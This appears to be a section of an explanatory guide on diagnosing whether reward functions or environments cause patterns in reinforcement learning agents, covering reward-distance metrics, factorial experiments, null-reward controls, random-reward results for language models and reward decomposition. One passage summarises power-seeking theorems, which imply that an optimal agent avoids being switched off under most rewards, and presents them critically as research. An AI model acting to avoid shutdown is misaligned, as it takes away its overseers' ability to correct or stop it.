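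EPIC can also fail to detect a difference that changes the best behaviour. In the corridor with two exits, a step reward of 0.1 makes the agent pace, while a step reward of −1 makes it leave by the wrong exit. EPIC treats these rewards as identical unless the comparison also includes the zero reward after an episode ends.

Another difficulty is that the averages in EPIC include moves that an agent can't make. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 cells. There are at least 10,000 combinations of starting cell, action and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. A data set from real runs contains rewards only for some of these.

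Missing transitions can prevent the shaping from cancelling. For example, suppose the potential rises by 1 per cell along a long corridor, and the data contain equally many moves left and right from every cell. If EPIC averages only over these moves, then away from the ends of the corridor, the average potential of the next cell equals the potential of the current cell, and the adjustment turns the shaping term F into γF plus a constant. With γ = 0.99, this removes only 1% of the shaping, so two rewards with the same best policies can look very different under EPIC.

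Nyanhongo and colleagues review two later distances between reward functions. DARD relies on transitions that are closer to what is physically possible, but remains sensitive to missing data. The STARC family gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss of return. Its most accurate members require estimates of the return a policy will collect from each state. Producing these estimates can take about as much computation as the training that a direct comparison is meant to avoid.

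Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the adjustment so that it depends less on which transitions the data contain. They tested it in seven domains, including grids, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. In the last experiment, they inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than under the earlier distances. SRRD is therefore useful for recognizing agents from limited data, but this is an easier test than predicting how much return someone with a different goal would lose by using an agent's reward.

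## How can one test whether the reward or the environment causes a pattern?

In the corridor with two exits, an agent that loses 1 per step leaves by the worthless exit. The step penalty might cause this, or the exit might. Watching more runs can't show which, because every run has the same reward and the same corridor. To test the reward, engineers need to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still leaves early. They can then test the corridor by changing it and keeping the reward the same.

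### Varying the reward and the environment separately

A test for this has five steps:

1. Define the pattern as a number before training any agents, for example the share of runs that end at the exit. Someone who chooses the measure after watching the runs can find a pattern in almost anything.
2. Change the reward and keep the environment, the learning algorithm and its settings the same.
3. Change the environment and keep the reward the same.
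4. Train agents with many random seeds under each condition.
5. If the environment is small enough, compute the best policy exactly.

Running only a few seeds leaves a lot of doubt about how often a pattern occurs. If none of three runs shows the pattern, it could still occur in up to 63% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. That limit falls to 26% if none of ten runs shows it, and to about 10% if none of thirty does.

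The exact calculation excludes the learner's effects. If trained agents use the exit but no best policy does, the learning method is responsible. The calculation should list every policy that ties for best, not only the one a program returns. Doubling every reward, as described earlier, is another way to check for the learner's effects.

### Four versions of the corridor

As before, the goal gives a reward of 5 and is eight steps away, while the exit gives no reward and is two steps away. Combining two step rewards with two corridors gives four cases, each small enough to solve by hand.

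| Step reward | Exit present | Exit absent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | leaves by the exit (−2, against −3 for the goal) | goes to the goal (−3) |
| −0.5 | goes to the goal (1, against −1 for the exit) | goes to the goal (1) |

The agent leaves early in only one of the four cells. When the exit is present, changing the step reward from −0.5 to −1 raises the share of early exits from 0% to 100%, but the same change has no effect when the exit is absent. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is (100 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 100 percentage points. The early exits require both the −1 reward and the exit, so they can't be attributed to the reward or the environment alone.

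Changing one thing at a time can mislead in two ways. If the test starts from a corridor with no exit and a step reward of −0.5, adding the exit alone has no effect, and neither does raising the penalty alone, so both look harmless. If it starts from the corridor in which the agent leaves early, either removing the exit or lowering the penalty fixes the problem, so each looks like the whole cause.

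The early exit still counts as reward-induced bias, but the reward isn't necessarily the only cause or the best thing to change. If the exit is a fire door that has to stay, though, the engineers will have to change the penalty.

Published experiments seldom test all four combinations of reward and environment. The study of particles in heated fluid, described earlier, came close by varying both the reward's weights and the flow. More often, researchers vary one factor and hold the other fixed.

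### Three rewards in one climate model

In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained agents with three reward functions in the same simplified model of the climate and the economy. The state consists of excess carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. At each step, the agent can do nothing, halve the relative cost of renewables, halve the rate of economic growth, or do both. The system ends up either at a "green" point, where output and renewable knowledge keep growing, or at a "black" point, where the economy is stagnant and carbon is high.

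One reward grew with the distance from dangerous limits on carbon and output. Another was the same, but was halved when the agent used one type of intervention and quartered when it used both. The last gave 1 for reaching the green point, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

Among agents trained with a version of Q-learning, those that reached the green point began the same way under all three rewards. About 75% of their first 50 actions combined both interventions, and the other 25% only made renewables cheaper. They did this even when combining the interventions reduced the reward for that step by three quarters. Their later actions differed, and agents whose reward was reduced for intervening switched to doing nothing as often as possible. Wolf and colleagues infer that the environment has a natural bottleneck that an agent must pass through early to reach the green point.

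The model's equations support this. Output grows exponentially and needs ever more energy, which comes from fossil fuels if knowledge of renewables is lacking. From some starting states, every agent failed, whatever its reward.

But all three rewards favour roughly the same destination. Agents rewarded for reaching the same place through a bottleneck will make the same opening moves, and a reward for burning as much coal as possible would presumably lead to different ones. The comparison also covers only agents that succeeded, with three seeds per condition. It supports the claim that the route to the green point is narrow, which is a fact about the environment, but not the claim that agents will take that route whatever the reward.

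### One reward on many terrains

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) instead varied the environment in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each body had the same reward on every terrain, mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque and a few body-specific terms. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls and hovering platforms, and the program generated a new course for every episode.

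The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged robot learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for moving forwards. The reward had no term for jumping, crouching or turning. These skills appeared in nearly every training run for the two simpler bodies.

A walker whose hurdles grew taller along the course improved faster than one that met tall and low hurdles in random order, because an agent has to clear a hurdle by chance before it can learn from doing so. In some tests, agents trained on hurdles coped better with changes in friction, slope or motor strength than agents trained on flat ground.

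The terrain therefore determined whether the gait included jumps, but only because the agent was rewarded for moving forwards. An agent rewarded for standing still would have no reason to clear a hurdle. Like the early exit in the corridor, jumping depends on both the reward and the environment. But it is not a bias, because the task was to get along the course.

Results for the humanoid were much less consistent, with gaits that varied a great deal between seeds even when the reward, terrain and settings were the same. Some of the odd gaits were slower, which suggests that learning had got stuck, while others were different solutions that worked just as well. Heess and colleagues report that the outcome was sensitive to the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward, the rule for ending an episode and the initial weights. Someone who trained one humanoid on each terrain could easily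 mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the terrain.

### Drawing the reward at random

One can test this by drawing many rewards at random and counting how often the best policy shows the pattern. This is more general than comparing two or three chosen rewards, which doesn't show how the agent would behave under all the others.

Suppose an agent must choose between two moves. The first leads to a single ending, and the second leads to a choice of three. The agent reaches any ending in two steps, then stays there and collects that ending's reward at each step. There are no other rewards. A researcher draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second move is best with probability 3/4.

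The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because four different numbers can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders, and 6 of those put the highest number on the single ending. The agent also doesn't have to be good at its task. An agent that always seeks the worst ending, or one that picks an ending at random, also takes the second move three-quarters of the time.

The second move leads to more endings, so the structure of the environment explains a preference for it without any special feature of the reward. If an agent takes the first move instead, the particular reward it received is worth examining.

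Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of counting into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fix the environment dynamics and let the reward for each state vary. Suppose that states on the two sides can be matched so that every future available after the first move has a counterpart after the second. Swapping the rewards of matched states then turns any reward function that favours the first move into one that favours the second, so at least as many reward functions favour the second move as the first. Under some further conditions on how the two sides connect, this holds for every discount factor.

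Another theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. It compares sets of long-run outcomes, such as states where the agent can stay forever, and requires symmetry that is less exact. The theorem implies that if being switched off is a single dead end and the agent could otherwise settle in several different states, avoiding being switched off is best under most rewards.

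Turner and colleagues describe this as a tendency to seek power. They define a state's power as how well the best policy can do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random draws.

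The theory suggests that a robot crossing a room with a vase should usually not break it right away, because breaking it leaves the robot fewer options. But in the grid with the vase, the best policy for a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9 breaks it. Most rewards would not produce this pattern, so the particular reward and discount factor explain it.

### From best policies to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that don't find the best policy, provided that changing the reward can redirect the agent's choice. If every reward that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead it to the larger set, then at least n times as many rearrangements lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. At the fork above, n is 3.

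In an example based on the video game Pac-Man, one direction leads to a ghost and death, and the other leads to a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a fruit has the highest value in four of them. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always walks into the ghost regardless of its reward.

Poor exploration by the learning algorithm can also cause a pattern. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past deadly traps to leave the first room. Far more final screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so most rewards for the final screen make leaving the best choice. But Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm for neural networks, doesn't explore well enough to leave the room under any of the item-based rewards they consider. A researcher who trained DQN on a thousand such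 rewards would see it stay in the room every time, and might wrongly conclude that the environment favours staying. An algorithm that explores better, or an exact calculation in a smaller game, would reveal the mistake.

The test's bigger weakness is its choice of distribution. It counts all rearrangements equally, so it treats a reward for walking into the ghost as being as likely as a reward for eating the cherry. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good reward functions, so some rewards are far more likely than others in practice.

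The count also depends on how the researcher describes the environment, even when the environment itself stays the same. If the three endings at the fork are nearly the same outcome and always have the same reward, the second move is best only half the time. If a more detailed map divides the single ending into nine states with separate rewards, there are nine endings on one side and three on the other, and the second move is best a quarter of the time instead of three quarters.

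The discount factor γ also affects the result. Suppose the researcher draws a random reward for the first state after each move as well. With γ close to 1, the endings still mostly determine which move is better, and the second move is better in about 75% of draws. With γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so each move is better half the time.

In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the original result, Turner called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the result treats a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants, a view Turner had already disputed in the 2022 argument discussed earlier. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separately examines how far such theorems bear on the dangers of AI.

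One can test for the causes of a pattern by establishing what the best policies under a stated set of rewards have in common. Trained agents may not share the pattern, so one has to measure their behavior separately.

### Training on a reward without information

A null reward is zero, constant or random, so it carries no information about the task. If a pattern appears after an agent trains on a null reward, information in the real reward can't be the only cause of that pattern.

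A null reward can itself bias the agent. A random reward between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so when episodes vary in length, it acts like a fixed reward of 0.5 per step and encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Using random rewards that average zero, or making all episodes the same length, avoids this.

The most thorough use of such controls is in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, on 15 data sets of simulated walking and running and 15 tasks for a robot arm.

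On several data sets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, some agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than the behaviour in the data. They hopped forwards and stayed upright, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward multiplied by −1 should have learned to do the task as badly as possible.

Li and colleagues trace this to two causes that work together. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data don't cover. The data are also biased, because a recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls and doesn't show what happens afterwards. An agent that avoids actions the data don't cover therefore has to avoid falling. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It differs from survival bias because it occurs even when every reward is zero.

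The mechanism can be seen in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. In the recorded data, runs ended early if they touched the lava, while runs that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner trained on this data went to the key under each of three wrong rewards. An agent that only imitated the data failed, because the data contained many bad moves.

The explanation predicts when the effect should disappear, and the other data sets provide a test:

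- Every recording of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so a long run is no sign of a good one. In most of these data sets, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation.
- Some data sets for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d mix the behaviour of many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in good ways and bad. Agents there generally needed the true reward to do well.
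- Some data sets come from experts. Staying within them means acting like an expert, and on HalfCheetah and Walker2d all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards.

More varied data can thus make an agent more sensitive to a faulty reward, although researchers usually want data to be as varied as possible. The bias in the recordings can also favour something the designer doesn't want, in which case even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

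Li and colleagues measure how much the data help by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst return is 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst is 0, the score is 1. They recommend training on wrong rewards when evaluating any offline algorithm, because a good result might depend little on the reward.

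The null reward ruled out the reward as the source of the good behaviour. To identify the source, the researchers had to compare data sets and algorithms. In offline learning, either of these can cause a pattern, as can the reward or the environment.

### Language models rewarded by coin toss

A language model already has much knowledge and many habits when reinforcement learning begins, so a null-reward control is especially useful. With GRPO, the null reward has to be random, because the model learns nothing from equal rewards within a group. Assigning each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss changes the model, but on average it favours correct and wrong answers equally.

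In 2025, Shao and co-authors reported that Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models trained for mathematics, improved a lot on the MATH-500 test after training on random rewards, while most other models they tried did not. Researchers have since offered several explanations.

Shao and co-authors pointed to clipping, a limit on each update that can reinforce a model's existing habits, as the explanation. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and under their settings the rest of the learning signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what one would expect if that explanation were right. Clipping did make the model's answers less varied.

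Contamination is another possible cause. If the test questions were in the text that a model learned from, training might help it recall the answers without making it any better at mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given only the first part of a MATH-500 question, the model could often complete the question and answer it. As it trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned more and more probability to the correct answers on this test, but less to the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, which showed no signs of memorization, both probabilities fell.

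For comparison, Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench, whose questions had not leaked. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model learned to put its answers in the expected format.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because the strength of the model also matters. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small and possibly contaminated model, did not gain in the same way. But they also report signs of contamination in the Llama model's ancestors, so their results show that contamination alone is not enough for a gain without showing that a gain can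 happen in an uncontaminated model.

They explain the role of model strength with a model of misdirected credit. If n of G answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average, compared with correct rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. The loss always equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so correct answers get zero net advantage on average. This may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy should rise.

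Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that random rewards can help without leaked answers, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. One was saved at the end of pretraining on general text, and the other slightly later, after the first 5 billion tokens of "mid-training" on a more selective mixture.

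Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained each version on both sets, with 16 runs per combination, so that both versions saw exactly the same answers and rewards.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean change, in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
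| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

This is the same design as the corridor table, with learners and answers in place of rewards and exits. The later version gains more than the earlier one from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it was not using. But the answers matter almost as much as the learner, and the largest gain comes from training the later version on the better answers.

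The averages also hide large differences between runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the mean gain, and the other fifteen improved by only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison based on the later version's answers is more reliable because no single run dominates it.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. In runs without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned any answers from random tokens, but the instruction seems to have prompted useful habits that training could strengthen.

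How much the content of the reward matters depends on when reinforcement learning begins. When it began at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3, so most of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. When it began early in mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, although four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

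This spread may also explain why Oertell and co-authors (2025, as summarized by Chen and colleagues) found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. Random rewards change a model in random directions, and some models have more to gain when a change happens to help. The evidence for clipping is weak. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, while unused ability better fits the results on new arithmetic problems.

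To test a real reward, one can train the same starting model many times with that reward and many times with random rewards, then measure the difference between their average effects. Comparing only the best runs would overstate the effect of random rewards.

### Rules that belong to both reward and environment

A clean comparison requires deciding which parts of a task are reward and which are environment, and for some rules the choice is arbitrary.

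Rules for ending an episode are the most common example. As explained earlier, ending the episode at the corridor's exit is equivalent to leaving the agent there forever with zero reward. The end of the step penalty looks like a rule of the environment in the first description but is clearly part of the reward in the second.

Heess and colleagues' humanoid received a bonus at each time step for not falling. In some runs, the episode ended when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground, so a gait that stooped lower lost all future bonuses. Lowering the limit to 0.9 metres would be an edit to the simulation's code, but it would also change how much reward a stooping gait receives.

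Time limits have a similar effect. In the corridor with a step reward of 0.1, going straight to the goal earns 5.8. If the episode lasts at most 100 steps and the agent knows which step it is on, it does best to pace and enter the goal on step 100, for a return of 15. With a limit of eight steps, it has to go straight to the goal. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the survival bias appears only with the longer limit.

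The discount factor can represent either the designer's preference for earlier reward or a risk in the environment that the episode will end. An agent with γ = 0.99 ranks policies exactly as an undiscounted agent would if every step carried a 1% chance of ending the episode, because the probability that the episode is still running after t steps is 0.99ᵗ.

Researchers can avoid arguing over labels by treating each of these rules as a separate factor. Two versions each of the reward, the layout, the ending rule, the time limit and the discount factor make 32 combinations, or 320 training runs with ten seeds each. Training a walking robot that many times takes a lot of time and computing. For a corridor, a computer can solve all 32 combinations exactly in well under a second, and researchers can use the results to choose which ones to test on the robot.

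## How can one find the reward's influence in a trained controller?

When a trained controller behaves oddly, its engineers can rarely retrain it under dozens of combinations of reward and environment. But they can usually do much of the diagnosis with the controller, its logs and the reward function's code, and use what they find to choose the few training runs worth doing.

### Reading the logs

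A useful log records why each episode ended, how long it lasted, how many actions were at their limits and how much each term of the reward contributed. Any of these can be evidence of the reward's influence, but they can also have other causes.

| What the log shows | Possible cause in the reward | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run to the time limit without success | A bonus for every step | The agent never found the goal |
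| Episodes end early in failure | A penalty for every step | The task is still too hard for the agent |
| Most actions are at their limits | No action cost, which favours bang-bang control | Large updates pushed the network's output to the limit |
| One term supplies most of the return | Its coefficient is too large | Every behaviour earns that term |

The last row causes the most confusion. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The robot never falls, but it moves at only 0.1 metres per second. It collects 1,000 from the upright bonus, 100 from speed and −20 from effort, so the bonus makes up 93% of its return of 1,080.

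That share doesn't show that the bonus causes the shuffle. If the robot could walk at 1 metre per second just as safely, it would earn the same 1,000 for staying upright, so the bonus would favour neither gait. The bonus matters only if one gait keeps the robot upright for longer. If the faster gait ended in a fall after 400 steps, it would return 400 + 400 − 80 = 720, less than the shuffle's 1,080. Without the bonus, the faster gait would return 320 and the shuffle only 80.

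*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of comparison. An engineer takes a trajectory that shows the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. The altered trajectory has to be physically possible, and this requirement is the method's weak point. In the example, the answer depends on knowing when the faster gait would cause a fall.

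Logs are easier to interpret when the return measures something recognizable. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1 per step until the goal, which makes the return the negative of the time taken. If the reward also contains hints, Knox suggests plotting the return with the hints against the return without them. When only the return with hints rises during training, the agent is learning to collect hints. Researchers often leave out this information. Only three of the eight driving papers with such hints that Knox and colleagues examined closely reported returns at all, so readers of the other five can't easily tell a bad reward from poor learning.

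### Moving one coefficient from zero to dominance

In a sweep, an engineer varies one coefficient from zero up to values at which its term outweighs all the others. If the reward is a weighted sum, the first pass needs no training, because the log contains each term's total for each trajectory and a spreadsheet can recalculate the returns for any coefficient. For the walking robot, with an upright bonus of b per step, the returns are as follows.

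| Upright bonus b | Shuffle (80 + 1,000b) | Faster gait, falls at step 400 (320 + 400b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 480 |
| 1 | 1,080 | 720 |
| 10 | 10,080 | 4,320 |

The shuffle becomes the better choice when b exceeds 0.4. A very large bonus could make the robot stand still. If shuffling caused a fall halfway through the episode 2% of the time, standing still would be better than shuffling for b above about 8, because the bonus lost to falls would outweigh the reward for moving.

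The recalculation has to use the discount factor from training. With γ = 0.99, a reward 400 steps away counts for less than 2% of its value, so the fall hardly matters at the start of an episode. At b = 1, the faster gait is worth about 177 and the shuffle 108, and the shuffle overtakes it only when b reaches about 39. If training used this discount factor, the bonus would not explain the shuffle, and the engineers should then ask whether the robot ever discovered the faster gait.

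A spreadsheet can only compare behaviours that someone has recorded or imagined, and a new coefficient may favour a gait that nobody has seen. So the engineers still need to train at a few coefficient values on either side of the predicted change. Starting each run from the existing controller saves time, but a controller that no longer explores may keep its old gait whatever the coefficient.

Testing a single coefficient can be misleading. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep over the coefficient of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small grid task, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded in 99.8% of episodes without the bonus. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, they succeeded in 100%, 14.8% and 4.5%. Someone who tested only one coefficient could conclude that the bonus was harmless at 0.01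 or very harmful at 0.1. On a larger version of the grid, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without the bonus and in less than 1% at each of the three coefficients. The sweep reveals little there because agents nearly always fail even without the bonus.

### Splitting the value of a single action

Logs and sweeps describe whole runs. To explain one action, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each term c of the reward its own value function. The values add up to the ordinary one:

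Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The difference Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) measures how much term c favours action a₁ over a₂. Suppose the walking robot chooses a short step over a long one, and the differences are +6 for staying upright, −3 for speed and +1 for effort. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only the upright bonus, because 6 exceeds 3. If both steps were equally safe, the upright difference would be zero, however much of the return came from the bonus.

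*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing in the video game Gopher. Moving left was better by 0.396 on the reward term for the gopher and worse by 0.047 on the term for the ground, so the gopher term explains the choice to move left without firing.

Engineers who already have a controller can leave it unchanged and estimate the separate values from new runs. Those runs must include some actions the controller would normally avoid, or there will be no data on them.

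When an agent learns the separate values as it trains, their accuracy depends on the update rule. An earlier method, HRA, updates each value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that term alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every term's value using the same next action, the one with the highest total value. They prove that this rule finds the best policy and the correct value for each term, provided the values are stored in a table and standard conditions hold.

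They compared the rules on a grid with gold, cliffs and treasure. The HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its value for the gold term assumed it would collect gold after the wasted move, while its value for the treasure term assumed it would go straight to the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode and any chance of collecting gold, so the sum of the two values was higher for waiting. The reward alone does not explain this behaviour, which looks like survival bias, because agents trained on the same reward with two other rules learned the best path.

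HRA also produced what looks like termination bias. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land gently between two flags, the HRA agent crashed on purpose. The separate values showed that it preferred not to fire its engine, to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Agents trained with the other rules landed safely under the same reward. An engineer who saw only the crashes and the list of penalties would probably have blamed the reward.

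Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA's separate values can be wrong even when the agent performs well. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA after checking that it learned about as well as an ordinary method on a highway-driving task, but that check doesn't show that the separate values are right. Checking the values' signs can reveal some errors. A term that only ever penalizes can't have a positive value, yet some of HRA's penalty terms had large positive ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced them to small early errors from the optimizer, which later updates amplified.

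In the Lunar Lander agents that landed, the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad determined almost every decision, even close to the ground. The reward for landing and the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. Correctly applied potential-based shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it can't explain these decisions. If the estimated value of the shaping term differs greatly between two actions, either the shaping isn't potential-based or the estimates are inaccurate.

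Later work has extended the method to harder settings. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies it to a robot that chooses actions from camera images, again using the same next action for every term. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) adapts it to soft actor-critic and adds a measure of how much each term influences the agent's decisions. The adapted version performs similarly to the original algorithm. For reward code that mixes its terms, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the function so that it returns each term separately.

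One can also split value by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains an agent to predict the reward at each future step instead of one total. For the walking robot, a steady expected reward of about 1 per step would suggest that the robot expects to keep standing, but it wouldn't show which reward term the 1 comes from. Both splits describe what the agent expects, which may differ from what will happen.

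### Checking the reward without an agent

An engineer can also test a reward function before training by writing down pairs of trajectories, judging which one in each pair is better, and checking whether it has the higher return. Only two of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues compared pass this test, and even those could allow far too many crashes.

To measure this tolerance, Knox and colleagues calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function ranked driving below staying parked. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash halfway −50. Driving and parking then tie at five successful trips per crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres, the car covers 50 kilometres on the successful trips and 5 on the failed one, so the tie falls at one crash every 55 kilometres. To move it to one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a crash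 return of about −100,000.

Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be rated acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but that is enough to show a gap this large. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers might reply that a huge crash penalty would teach an inexperienced agent never to move, just as action penalties made other agents stop exploring. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but object to permanently weakening the reward to avoid it. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty to its true level as the agent improves.

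They also recommend checking the reward function for missing and redundant terms. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both penalize damage to the car, so a designer may count that damage twice without noticing. In one paper they reviewed, the reward encouraged racing cars to stay near the centre of the track. The paper reported that this kept the cars from finding the best trajectories.

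Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison of trajectories into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of trajectories that a person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Scaling the reward doesn't change the score. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either in tasks that never end, if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

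The driving example with a gamble has four options and so six pairs. The reward ranks five pairs as a person would, but it ranks a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the crash return were −90, the two would tie, and the score would rise to 5/√30, or about 0.91. A designer could easily be satisfied with that score, even though the reward would still rate staying parked no higher than a risk that most people would refuse. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a trivial one.

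It also covers only the trajectories someone ranks. In the corridor, pairs that all began one cell to the right would miss the early exit. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a four-by-four grid where an agent needs food and water, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

They tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for this grid. When participants saw only the functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart added. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's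 performance measure, so it had none of the errors a person would make. The study also did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asking 11 practitioners to choose all eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone saw the return of each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of landings on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

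The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. The five participants in the control group had a mean success rate of 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. This is possible only if one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants with it adjusted the weights 44 times on average and those without it 50 times.

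The researchers therefore made a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximize directly. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the resulting rewards worked at least as well as those from the usual method of learning from comparisons. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles.

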